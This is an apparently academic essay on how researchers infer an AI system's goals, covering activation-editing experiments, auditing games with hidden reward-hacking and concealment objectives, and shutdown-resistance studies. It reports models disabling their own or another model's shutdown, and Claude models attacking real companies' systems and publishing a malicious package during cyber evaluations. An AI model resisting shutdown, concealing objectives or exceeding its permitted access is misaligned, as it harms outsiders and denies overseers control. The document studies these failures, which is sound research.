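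About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds to positions in the maze. In eleven of them, the researchers saw high activations where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the different maze, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

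Next, the researchers set one of 32,768 activations to a high value. The mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the corresponding part of the maze. It had to find its way through the corridors to get there, so it could still navigate.

The edits controlled the mouse only partly. Mini and colleagues measured the average probability, per step, that the mouse would take the direct path to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move or a pause only about 3% of the time, although it could still arrive after a detour. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest to target. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, which suggests that other parts of the network also track it.

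The channels that Mini and colleagues call goal representations seem to carry only the position of the target, and the rest of the network takes the mouse there. When they also subtracted from the network's activity the difference that the presence of cheese made, the mouse in most mazes behaved as if there were no cheese. The same subtraction worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a change in how much the mouse wanted cheese should work wherever the cheese is. These experiments give better evidence than a probe could, because they show that the state steers behaviour, but editing that state is more like moving the cheese than making the mouse want something else.

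### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable, and planning helps. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network with no built-in model of the game had learned to plan. They trained probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the researchers made the player wait five steps before moving.

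To test whether these plans cause moves, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long way to push one box. The network normally takes the short way. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the direction for the right move at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the network went on to solve the level by the long route:

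| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe directions | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random directions | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe directions | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random directions | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

General damage can't explain these successes, because the network still had to solve the puzzle. But the random directions often worked too, with results that varied widely between random sets. Merely disturbing the right squares can therefore be enough to divert the network from its usual route.

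Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found individual channels that hold such plans in a similar network. When they erased what 59 of these channels carried over from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 11%, compared with 41% for a random 37 of the plan channels. Editing channels to make the network choose a different move worked 88% of the time with the channels for planned movements, and 99.7% of the time with channels that hold only the next move. The higher figure is weaker evidence of a plan, let alone a goal, because the next-move channels are almost the network's output.

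A network that carries a plan from one step to the next should need less computation. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best Sokoban network that kept its activity between steps had four layers and outscored the best network without this memory, which had eight. This fits the idea, but scores alone do not show whether the memory contains a plan.

Bush and colleagues located a plan without changing the goal, since their edits changed the route but the boxes still ended up on the targets. Taufeeque and colleagues also found channels that mark the positions of targets. Editing these to mark an empty square would be the counterpart of the maze experiment, and it would be just as unclear whether the network had a new goal or had misperceived where the target was. An edit that made the network skilfully push boxes into, say, corners in any level would be clearer evidence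 of a changed goal.

### Giving a robot a different task from the inside

The most direct test of the redirection criterion so far comes from Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*. They used OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements, on ten simulated tasks that share one scene. Only the instruction determines which task the robot should do. They counted an edit as successful if the robot actually carried out the other task:

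| Edit | Runs redirected |
|---|---|
| Fixed change to the instruction's words, layer 8 | 12 of 18 |
| Fixed changes, or a single replacement before the movement begins, layers 12 to 20 | 0 of 158 |
| Replacement at every number of the movement command, layer 16 | 7 of 18 |
| Replacement at every number of the movement command, layer 24 | 15 of 18 |

OpenVLA outputs each movement command as a series of numbers. When Srivastava and Aqlan replaced the activity at layer 16 just before the first number, that number moved 95% of the way to its value for a different task, but the other five moved at most 4% of the way. The model could still attend to the unedited instruction while producing them. Checking only the first number would have made the edit look successful.

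The two edits that worked best are also the hardest to interpret. Changing the activity at the instruction's words early in the network is much like changing the words. Replacing the activity at every number late in the network with activity from a run on the other instruction is close to copying that run's movements. A compact goal state would lie somewhere between these two stages, where the fixed edits failed. However, most of these failures came in batches of 18 runs, and zero successes in 18 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 18%.

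The same experiments show that a probe for the robot's goal can mislead. When the researchers told the robot not to do a task, it did the task in 95 of 120 runs and stalled in the other 25. The probe identified the forbidden task as the goal in all 120 runs, so it was detecting the task named in the instruction, whether or not the robot did it.

Language models show a similar gap between reading a state and using it to control behaviour. In the grid experiments by Arghal and colleagues, replacing activity in a single layer did not affect the model's choices. The choices changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a grid with a key and a locked door. Editing its activations during reasoning gave them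 only limited control over its choices, but when they transplanted written reasoning from another decision, the model's choice followed that reasoning. Some of what steers such a model may therefore be in the text it has written, which an edit to one activation cannot change. These experiments concern the model's next move, though, which can change while its goal stays the same.

### Searching for an objective that someone put there

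Nobody knows for certain what the maze agent's goal is, so nobody can check whether an experiment has found it. Auditing games avoid this problem because one group of researchers trains an objective into a model and other people try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which four teams examined a language model with a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. The model had also been trained to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found it. In another game that year, auditors with access only to the models' outputs could not identify the ones that deliberately underperformed.

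Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and had an AI agent investigate them. The agent could always chat with the model, and in each set of runs it also had one extra tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right:

| Extra tool | Access needed | Success |
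|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| Automated continuation of raw text | Inputs and outputs | 58.0% |
| Automated writing of the user's messages | Inputs and outputs | 53.2% |
| Automated choice of how the answer begins | Inputs and outputs | 51.6% |
| Adding a direction for honesty | Internal activations | 22.3% |

An investigator used a trick from the 2025 game with four teams, which is to make a model write the user's next message. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator then compared how it treated people from different companies. This exposed that the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No tool that used internal activations helped to expose this behaviour.

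Internal access did help in some cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, in 8 of 16 when it could also see which concepts were active inside the model, and in 15 of 16 when it could instead choose how the model's answer began. The training mattered as much as the tools. For models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

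An investigator can win this game by describing what the model tends to do, without finding any internal state. Such a tendency is closer to a behavioural objective, and several of the 14 behaviours, such as flattery, are hardly goals. But the models would suit the redirection test because their makers know which behaviour they built into each one. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. If an edit made it favour another country's interests just as subtly, on topics the researchers had not used to find the edit, that would be strong evidence of a represented goal.

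### Lowering the value of the outcome

Psychologists can distinguish goals from habits in animals from behaviour alone, using a method called outcome devaluation, which *Place vs. Response Learning* traces to work by Adams and Dickinson in the 1980s. A rat learns to press a lever for food. Researchers then make the food unattractive, typically by pairing it with an injection that causes illness, and give the rat the lever again. If the rat stops pressing, its behaviour was goal-directed, and if it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants, the behaviour was a habit.

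The test takes place without any food because, as *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, delivering food would allow new learning. A rat that pressed the lever, got the unpleasant food and stopped pressing would show only that it had learned from the experience.

Letting an animal fill up on a reward can lower the reward's value without making the animal ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes to fill up on either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after filling up on the flavour they had earned. The other flavour is an important control, because a full mouse might press less whatever it had drunk. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a companion test that provides the reward whether or not the animal acts.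 Animals then act less, which suggests that they had been tracking what their action achieved.

*Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five experiments in which repetition failed to make people's behaviour more habitual, so long training does not guarantee a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that goal-directed actions can look like habits if the outcome has not lost enough value. Similarly, if an edit to a network is too weak, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has no goal.

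To apply the test to a trained network, the researcher has to change the value inside the network. The maze agent's weights no longer change after training, so cancelling the reward for cheese would have no effect, and every such network would appear to run on habit. One way would be to train the mouse further in small open rooms where touching the cheese loses points, then return it to full mazes with no more training. If it now avoided cheese at the end of long corridors, the many moves that used to lead there must have depended on a shared value for cheese. If it avoided only cheese right beside it, those moves were closer to habits. The researcher should also check that the mouse can still reach a second object that kept its value, because the extra training might just have damaged its navigation.

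Højmark and colleagues did something similar when they used training to change what o3 believed its grader rewarded. Telling a language model in the prompt that an outcome has become worthless would be a weaker test. Schulz and Scheuber point out that a model may give a response because its training text makes it likely, without having the process the response suggests, and plenty of text describes people giving up on things they no longer want.

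### Many tendencies instead of one goal

Many networks may have no single goal for these experiments to locate. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarises a theory by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner in which human values are "contextually activated influences on decision-making", or shards, built up by past rewards. Someone might have one shard that responds to friends and another that responds to food, but nothing that ranks every outcome. If a trained network is similar, editing any one state would not redirect all its behaviour.

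The main evidence comes from the maze agent, which Turner also helped to study. Predictions of whether the mouse would reach the cheese were right 82% of the time when based on three distances, compared with 71% for always guessing that it would. Two of the distances were between the cheese and the fork, one of them measured in a straight line, and the third was between the cheese and the corner. The evidence that the straight-line distance affects the mouse's behaviour is weak. Leaving it out lowered the accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points, and its estimated effect was zero or nearly so in five of 13 networks with different training regions. If it does have an effect, that would suggest that the sight of nearby cheese triggers a tendency to approach it, because the straight-line distance is irrelevant to a mouse that has to walk round walls.

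The edits are better evidence. Mini and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that drew the mouse towards the top right corner when they added it. When they added this direction and subtracted the one for cheese, they saw both effects, as we would expect if the two tendencies were separate.

A failed edit, by contrast, does not favour shards over a single goal, because a single goal stored in several copies would also survive a change to one of them. A backup attention head can similarly compensate for the loss of another. OpenVLA looks more like the single-goal case, since each number in its movement command can depend on the same instruction. If so, changing every copy at once should redirect the robot in all situations, whereas an edit to a shard should work only where that shard is active.

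The consistent choices that Brown and Young found could come from several tendencies rather than one underlying goal. An agent attracted separately to crosses and to red things would rank a red cross above a blue cross and a blue cross above a blue ring. Agents whose training targets had more distinct features also went after a wider range of objects, as they would if each feature added its own attraction. Since Brown and Young combined the results of many mazes for each pair, an agent that always preferred whichever object was closer could still have looked consistent in the totals if it also had a slight overall preference between the two.

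Anyone can divide an agent's behaviour into tendencies after seeing it, so the theory needs to predict behaviour in advance. The devaluation experiment with the mouse could test it. Researchers would use extra training to lower the value of cheese only in mazes where it lies near the top right corner, confirm that the mouse now avoids it there, and then test mazes where it lies far from that corner. If the mouse has a single value for cheese, the avoidance should carry over almost fully. If it has separate tendencies, it should keep seeking cheese in the mazes left out of the extra training, even though it can recognise the cheese in both kinds of maze.

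## Does a harmful act show a wrong goal or a wrong reading of the situation?

When Mini and colleagues edited the maze agent's activations, the mouse went somewhere new, apparently because its goal was still the cheese but it now represented the cheese as being in a different place. A harmful act by an AI model may likewise not come from a harmful goal. What a model does depends on its goals, how it reads its situation and what it is able to do, and many combinations of these lead to the same act. If the cup robot drops a cup into the rubbish bin, its goal may be to fill the bin, its grip may have failed on the way past, or it may have mistaken the bin for the shelf, which is the only one of these faults that better information would fix.

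### Any behaviour fits any goal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, however much of it an observer sees. They had in mind a machine that learns what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent. They split an agent into a reward function R, which scores each action in each state, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy π, the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. The planner stands for everything that connects wanting to doing, including biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. An observer who knows the policy perfectly can infer only that

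p(R) = π

For any policy and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The proof takes one step, because a planner that produces π whatever the reward function will always do. The robot that carries every cup to the left could therefore be any of these:

- It values nothing and runs a fixed routine.
- It gets a point for each movement it actually makes, and always chooses the movement that scores highest.
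- It loses a point for each movement it actually makes, and always chooses the movement that scores lowest.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule these explanations out, even though they look like cheating. This is the main result of Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the reward function and the planner. Anyone who has both can work out the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three odd explanations add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. The explanation "It wants cups on the shelf but doesn't notice when the shelf moves" cannot be much shorter than they are, and is probably longer.

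Reversing both a robot's goal and its way of choosing plans can also leave its behavior unchanged. A robot that aims to put cups on the shelf and plans sensibly acts exactly like one that aims to keep them off the shelf and always picks the worst plan for doing so. The second description is only slightly longer, so simplicity is a weak reason to prefer the first.

The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is very short. Given such a language, an observer needs assumptions about how the agent plans or what it might want, and cannot get them from observation. The inference from CoinRun rests on such an assumption. Langosco and colleagues saw that the agent dodged enemies skilfully and took it to be choosing its destination competently too. Few people would object to this assumption, but the agent's path does not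 prove it.

According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), researchers who already know what an agent is trying to achieve can work out the model of cause and effect implied by its competent responses to changes in its surroundings. If they know neither the goal nor the model, the same behaviour fits many pairings of the two. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) quantifies how much behaviour can reveal about a goal. If a hundred goals lead to only two observable behaviours, watching the agent can reveal at most one bit of information about its goal, but picking out one of a hundred equally likely goals takes about 6.6 bits.

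### Goals that training cannot separate

Armstrong and Mindermann place no limit on how irrational the agent can be, but the difficulty remains even for an agent that always acts optimally. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls this goal-environment ambiguity. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every version of the environment used in training. The paper proves that if the two goals diverge sharply elsewhere, a training method that does not favor any of the agents that perform perfectly in training over the others may produce one that misgeneralizes its goal, as the CoinRun agent did. It does not show how often this happens.

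One of its examples is a model that learns to judge whether pieces of code are correct. A human engineer labels every training example correctly, so "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would conclude" give the same answers on those examples. They differ on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to spot. If the model calls such code correct, the output alone doesn't show whether it missed the fault (a wrong reading) or noticed the fault and gave the engineer's answer anyway (a wrong goal).

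Mistakes in the labels make matters worse. If the engineer makes errors that the model can learn to predict, only a model that reproduces them gets a perfect score in training, so every fully capable model will imitate the engineer.

Researchers can separate goals from beliefs by training new beliefs into a model, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Changing the model's input often takes less work, but then the wording of the change matters a great deal.

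### Four models and one shutdown notice

Suppose a user asks a model to solve ten problems. After the third, a notice appears, saying that the computer will shut down when the model requests the next one. The model disables the shutdown and finishes the task. Whether it does this could depend on two things, how it ranks the task against a genuine order to shut down and whether it takes the notice to be one:

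| | Takes the notice as binding | Takes the notice as part of the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks shutdown above the task | Complies | Ignores the notice |
| Ranks the task above shutdown | Ignores the notice | Ignores the notice |

Three of the four models ignore the notice, so seeing a model ignore it rules out only the fourth. To tell a wrong ranking from a wrong reading, the user needs a message that changes only the reading, such as "The notice is genuine and is not part of the puzzle." If the models believe this, the one that had only misread the notice will comply, and the ones that rank the task higher will still ignore it.

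Suppose that before the message, a model that misreads the notice and a model that prefers the task each ignore the notice in 90% of runs. The likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing a model ignore the notice doesn't help tell the two apart. If the message reduces the rate to 5% for the model that misreads the notice and leaves it at 90% for the model that prefers the task, then ignoring the notice again favours a preference for the task by 18 to 1, while complying favours a misreading by 9.5 to 1.

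The message "Shutting down takes priority over the task" is less useful for telling a wrong ranking from a wrong reading. Language models take much of their ranking from their instructions, so the message could change the ranking as well as the reading. If a model then complies, it may have misread the earlier notice, or it may have ranked the task above shutting down until it got the message. If it still refuses, that is stronger evidence of a wrong ranking, unless the model treats the message as another part of the puzzle.

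### The dispute over shutdown resistance

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports an experiment much like this one on thirteen language models, with more than 100,000 trials. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, which circumvented the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the instruction was to allow shutdown even if this interfered with the task, and 2% when the message stated that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

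Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, tried a similar set-up on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs in each condition. The team used a strict measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately made the request that would shut it down:

| Condition | Complied |
|---|---|
| No advance word about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
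| Told that shutdown comes first, and how to comply | 100% |
| Told this, and that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown notice only after the task was finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions. The team concluded that the resistance came from unclear instructions, since the user had asked for two incompatible things without saying which mattered more.

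Gemini's written reasoning partly supports the misreading explanation. In the first condition, a third of the runs in which it did not comply included reasoning about whether the notice was part of the real challenge. In the second condition, where failures were rarer, 89% of them did. Many of these runs seem to belong in the right-hand column of the table of four models. But the instruction that removed the resistance also ranked shutdown above the task, so its success does not show that misreading was the whole cause.

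The results are better evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that valued its own continued operation above its instructions should have resisted after finishing the task, and most of all when it expected to be replaced. Gemini did not resist in any of the 1,000 runs in each condition, so the true rate in each is probably below 0.3%.

Palisade Research, the AI safety organisation that ran the original experiments, replied that it had never claimed a general survival drive and also thought the models were mainly trying to complete their task. This removes most of the apparent conflict, but the two groups still disagree about what changing the wording of a prompt can show. Palisade argues that enough searching will turn up a prompt that eliminates almost any behaviour, so finding one does not explain why the behaviour occurred. It adds that it found the resistance on roughly its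 second attempt. The DeepMind team replies, in effect, that when small changes of wording matter this much, the experiment is too noisy to measure any preference for survival.

DeepMind and Palisade also got different results from their strongest instructions. DeepMind's removed all resistance, while Palisade's left some in Grok 4. The results are compatible because DeepMind did not test Grok 4 and its instructions also told the models how to comply. When DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up, it worked less well than DeepMind's wording.

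The models may still have a small preference for survival. In an earlier round of experiments, Palisade warned models that they would never run again if the computer shut down, and all the models it tested resisted shutdown more often. But the warning was so artificial that the models may have treated it as a story.

The groups also disagree about how worrying a drive to complete tasks would be. The DeepMind team sees the behaviour as an accident risk, because a clear order of priorities fixes it. Critics in the online discussion answered that being switched off interferes with almost any task, so a model that works this out will tend to resist shutdown whatever its goal. Both points can be true, and the practical question is whether developers can keep stating the right priorities in situations they did not foresee.

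Thorstad doubts that the experiments are much evidence about catastrophes, because the models had only maths problems at stake, all the evidence came from one kind of task, and clear instructions worked on nearly every model except Grok 4. The last point may overstate how well instructions work, since Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly told not to.

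Later experiments make it harder to attribute every case to an unfinished task. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind found models rarely schemed to preserve themselves unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Kahn also describes an experiment in which researchers at two Californian universities left out such language and gave models jobs that would lead to the shutdown of another AI model. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. The assigned job did not require this, so task completion explains it poorly. The models might have been playing a part in what looked like a story, or their trained reluctance to do harm might have extended to harming other models. Dawn Song, who led the work, said her team did not know the reason.

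### Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents

The shutdown experiments were tests, so any model that suspected a test was right. But in several incidents in 2026, Claude models treated real companies as part of a test. Anthropic had set them capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's system and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open.

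Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. In the first, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model broke into an unrelated company's system and stopped after recognising that the company was real.

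Anthropic attributed the incidents mostly to a wrong reading of the situation. It said the models had carried out the exercise as instructed, usually while wrongly believing that everything they could reach was part of a simulation. The company saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own and considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of alignment. But it thought Mythos 5 had gone further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed. It was encouraged that the newest model had stopped.

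### What changed the judgement

On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer and harsher assessment. It said it had relied too heavily in July on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It now attributed the incidents to the configuration error and two faults in the models: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It still found no goal beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. The assessment also covered a fourth incident, which the first search had missed. It happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

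The models had read their situations in different ways:

| Model | What it took its targets to be | What it did about its doubts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Simulated | Explained them away and never tested them systematically |
| Internal research model | Simulated | Tested them at length and drew the wrong conclusion |
| Opus 4.7 | Real, but included in the exercise | Almost never asked whether it had permission |
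| Early Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Hardly raised any, but tried eight times to abandon the task |

The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident on its own, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly reached that judgement in its written reasoning for only 1.1%. The same comparison for the internal research model, covering the period when it was testing its surroundings, gave 66% and 31%. Both models could therefore recognise signs that the systems were real, but dismissed them at the time.

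The investigators then edited the record at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan and let the model continue. If a false belief had caused the attack, correcting the belief should have prevented it. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model's output described it as real or possibly real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead with its plan in about 45% of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that the system was live and on the public internet stopped all attempts by the original route, and even then the model looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

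Opus 4.7 needed a different correction because it already knew that the company was real. Asked about this during the attack, it said yes 89% of the time, and it said 75% of the time that it was authorised to go in. The investigators changed each belief separately:

| Change to the record | Runs in which Opus 4.7 kept engaging with the company's system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Evidence of a long-established business | 67% |
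| Notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This is the kind of clarification the shutdown table needs. Its result suggests that a false belief about permission explains much of what Opus 4.7 did. The belief doesn't fully excuse the model, though, because it questioned its permission in only 1.5% of re-runs, and every time someone asked who had granted permission, it conceded that it had none.

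The re-runs also undermined the most encouraging finding from July, that the internal research model had backed off after recognising a real company. When the investigators restarted the model from the point of recognition, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. As with other inconsistent failures, one run had been a poor guide to the model's usual behaviour. But backing off did depend on the evidence that the company was real, because the rate fell to zero when the investigators replaced the company's name with a fictitious one.

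Mythos 5's own recent activity may have been part of the problem, apart from any goal or belief. The model stopped at once in 90% of runs when the last thing it had read was a reminder to attack only the systems named in the task. When three of its own turns followed the reminder, it stopped in 40%. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, and found the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

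### Re-enacting the incidents

Anthropic also built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, respectively. In another set of tasks, a model could succeed only by crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. The older Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, 70%.

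The re-enactments show that Mythos 5's behaviour was not a one-off, but they are a weak test of its cause. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had described the situation as fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the other 24% it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors. The models were right that something was fake, because the whole exercise was a simulation. An automated auditor was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use.

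Anthropic left some exercises out of Mythos 5's training that were meant to teach it to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. Another version was trained from the same partly trained model with more of these exercises. It averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This fits the idea that bias comes partly from a drive to finish, because a model taught that it may give up should then read evidence more fairly. But the comparison used only twelve scenarios, scored by another model, and the extra exercises may have taught other things too.

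### When discounting evidence is a sign of motivation

A model can dismiss good evidence for innocent reasons. Mythos 5 had read in its prompt that it had no internet access, and the copies that judged each output separately had not seen the rest of the record. Much of a model's training also takes place in simulations, which may lead it to expect to be in one.

How far this excuses the model depends on how much evidence it saw. Suppose the prompt made it 99% sure that it was in a simulation, and each new output was four times as probable on the real internet. One output would raise the probability that the internet was real from 1% to only about 4%, so dismissing the first sign would be sensible. After four independent outputs the probability would be 72%, and after six it would be 98%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It could have kept trusting the prompt that long only if the outputs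 were far from independent, as they would be if someone had built a replica of the whole internet. The internal research model adopted this theory, which fits any evidence.

Motivation becomes a better explanation when the model's reading of the situation changes with the stakes while the evidence stays the same. There are some signs of this. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the investigators described the question as private, and in 13% otherwise. When it had admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. When the internal research model was offered a way to end the task without penalty just after its original target disappeared, it always took it within four turns. Anthropic's tools for reading the model's activations gave similar evidence, which the company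 considers weak.

A cleaner test would keep the whole record but change the task so that the opposite conclusion lets the model continue. The model might, for example, get a task that it can complete only on the real internet and must abandon in a simulation. If it then accepted the same outputs as real, the task would be determining how it reads them. If it still called them simulated, the cause would be its expectations.

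A model's decision can show a wrong priority even when the model sincerely doubts that its target is real. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5%. At that probability, carrying on is worthwhile only if the harm to outsiders from attacking a real target would be less than 20 times as bad as finishing the exercise is good. Attacking a stranger's system to win a practice exercise is surely worse than that. The decision was therefore wrong even if the estimate was right, and the estimate may also have been too low.

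A separate incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives more direct evidence of this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting outsiders in nine of 43 test runs, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model again gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend that evaluators count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has said that it is in a simulation. That seems right when the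 model's reasons are bad or its answers contradict them, but the behaviour is much weaker evidence of a wrong goal when the model correctly recognises a harmless exercise and would stop if it were real.

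## Do rare and adversarial inputs expose the ordinary mechanism?

Simon's overloaded bridge fails because of properties its materials always had. But a strange input may put a model into a state that ordinary inputs never produce, as an ablation can. The model's failure would then reveal little about how it usually works.

Suppose a pattern of dots makes the cup robot let go of its cup too early. The robot may recognise the shelf by an exact shade of blue that the dots happen to contain. If so, it should also make mistakes without the dots, such as missing the shelf more often when evening light changes the shelf's colour. Or the dots may trigger a quirk that plays no part in the robot's normal work, in which case the failure doesn't help researchers predict what the robot will do on other days. A good test of a failure on an extreme input is therefore whether it lets researchers predict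 new behaviour on ordinary inputs. Famous failures of image classifiers, Go programs and language models differ greatly in how well they meet this test.

### How a small change flips a label

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers. A photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection with ten classes such as cats and trucks, has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours). A very simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight of 0.1 or −0.1 and answer "cat" if the sum is above zero. If the numbers run from 0 to 1, a change of 8/255 to each is hard to see. Random changes of that size mostly cancel and shift the sum by about 0.17. But raising every number with a positive weight and lowering every number with a negative one shifts the sum by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255 ≈ 9.6.

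Real networks are more complicated, but an attacker can do much the same by calculating how each number affects the output, taking a small step in the most damaging direction and repeating. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these attacks alter patterns that really do help to tell the classes apart, whereas researchers had tended to see the resulting errors as aberrations. They define a feature as any quantity computed from the image. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst small change to every image. A dog's ears are probably a robust feature. A faint texture more common in photographs of dogs could be useful without being robust.

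To test this, they altered each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that an ordinary network gave it a different label, and then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a cat might now carry the label "dog", although people would still see a cat. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary photographs with correct labels, where guessing would score 10%:

| Training images | Accuracy on ordinary photographs |
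|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% |
| Altered, with new labels chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

The last row is the best evidence. If every cat in training is labeled "dog", a network that relies on what people can see will call real cats dogs and should score close to zero. To reach 43.7%, it must have learned features from the alterations that also occur in real photographs of dogs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) also reports such features in medical images.

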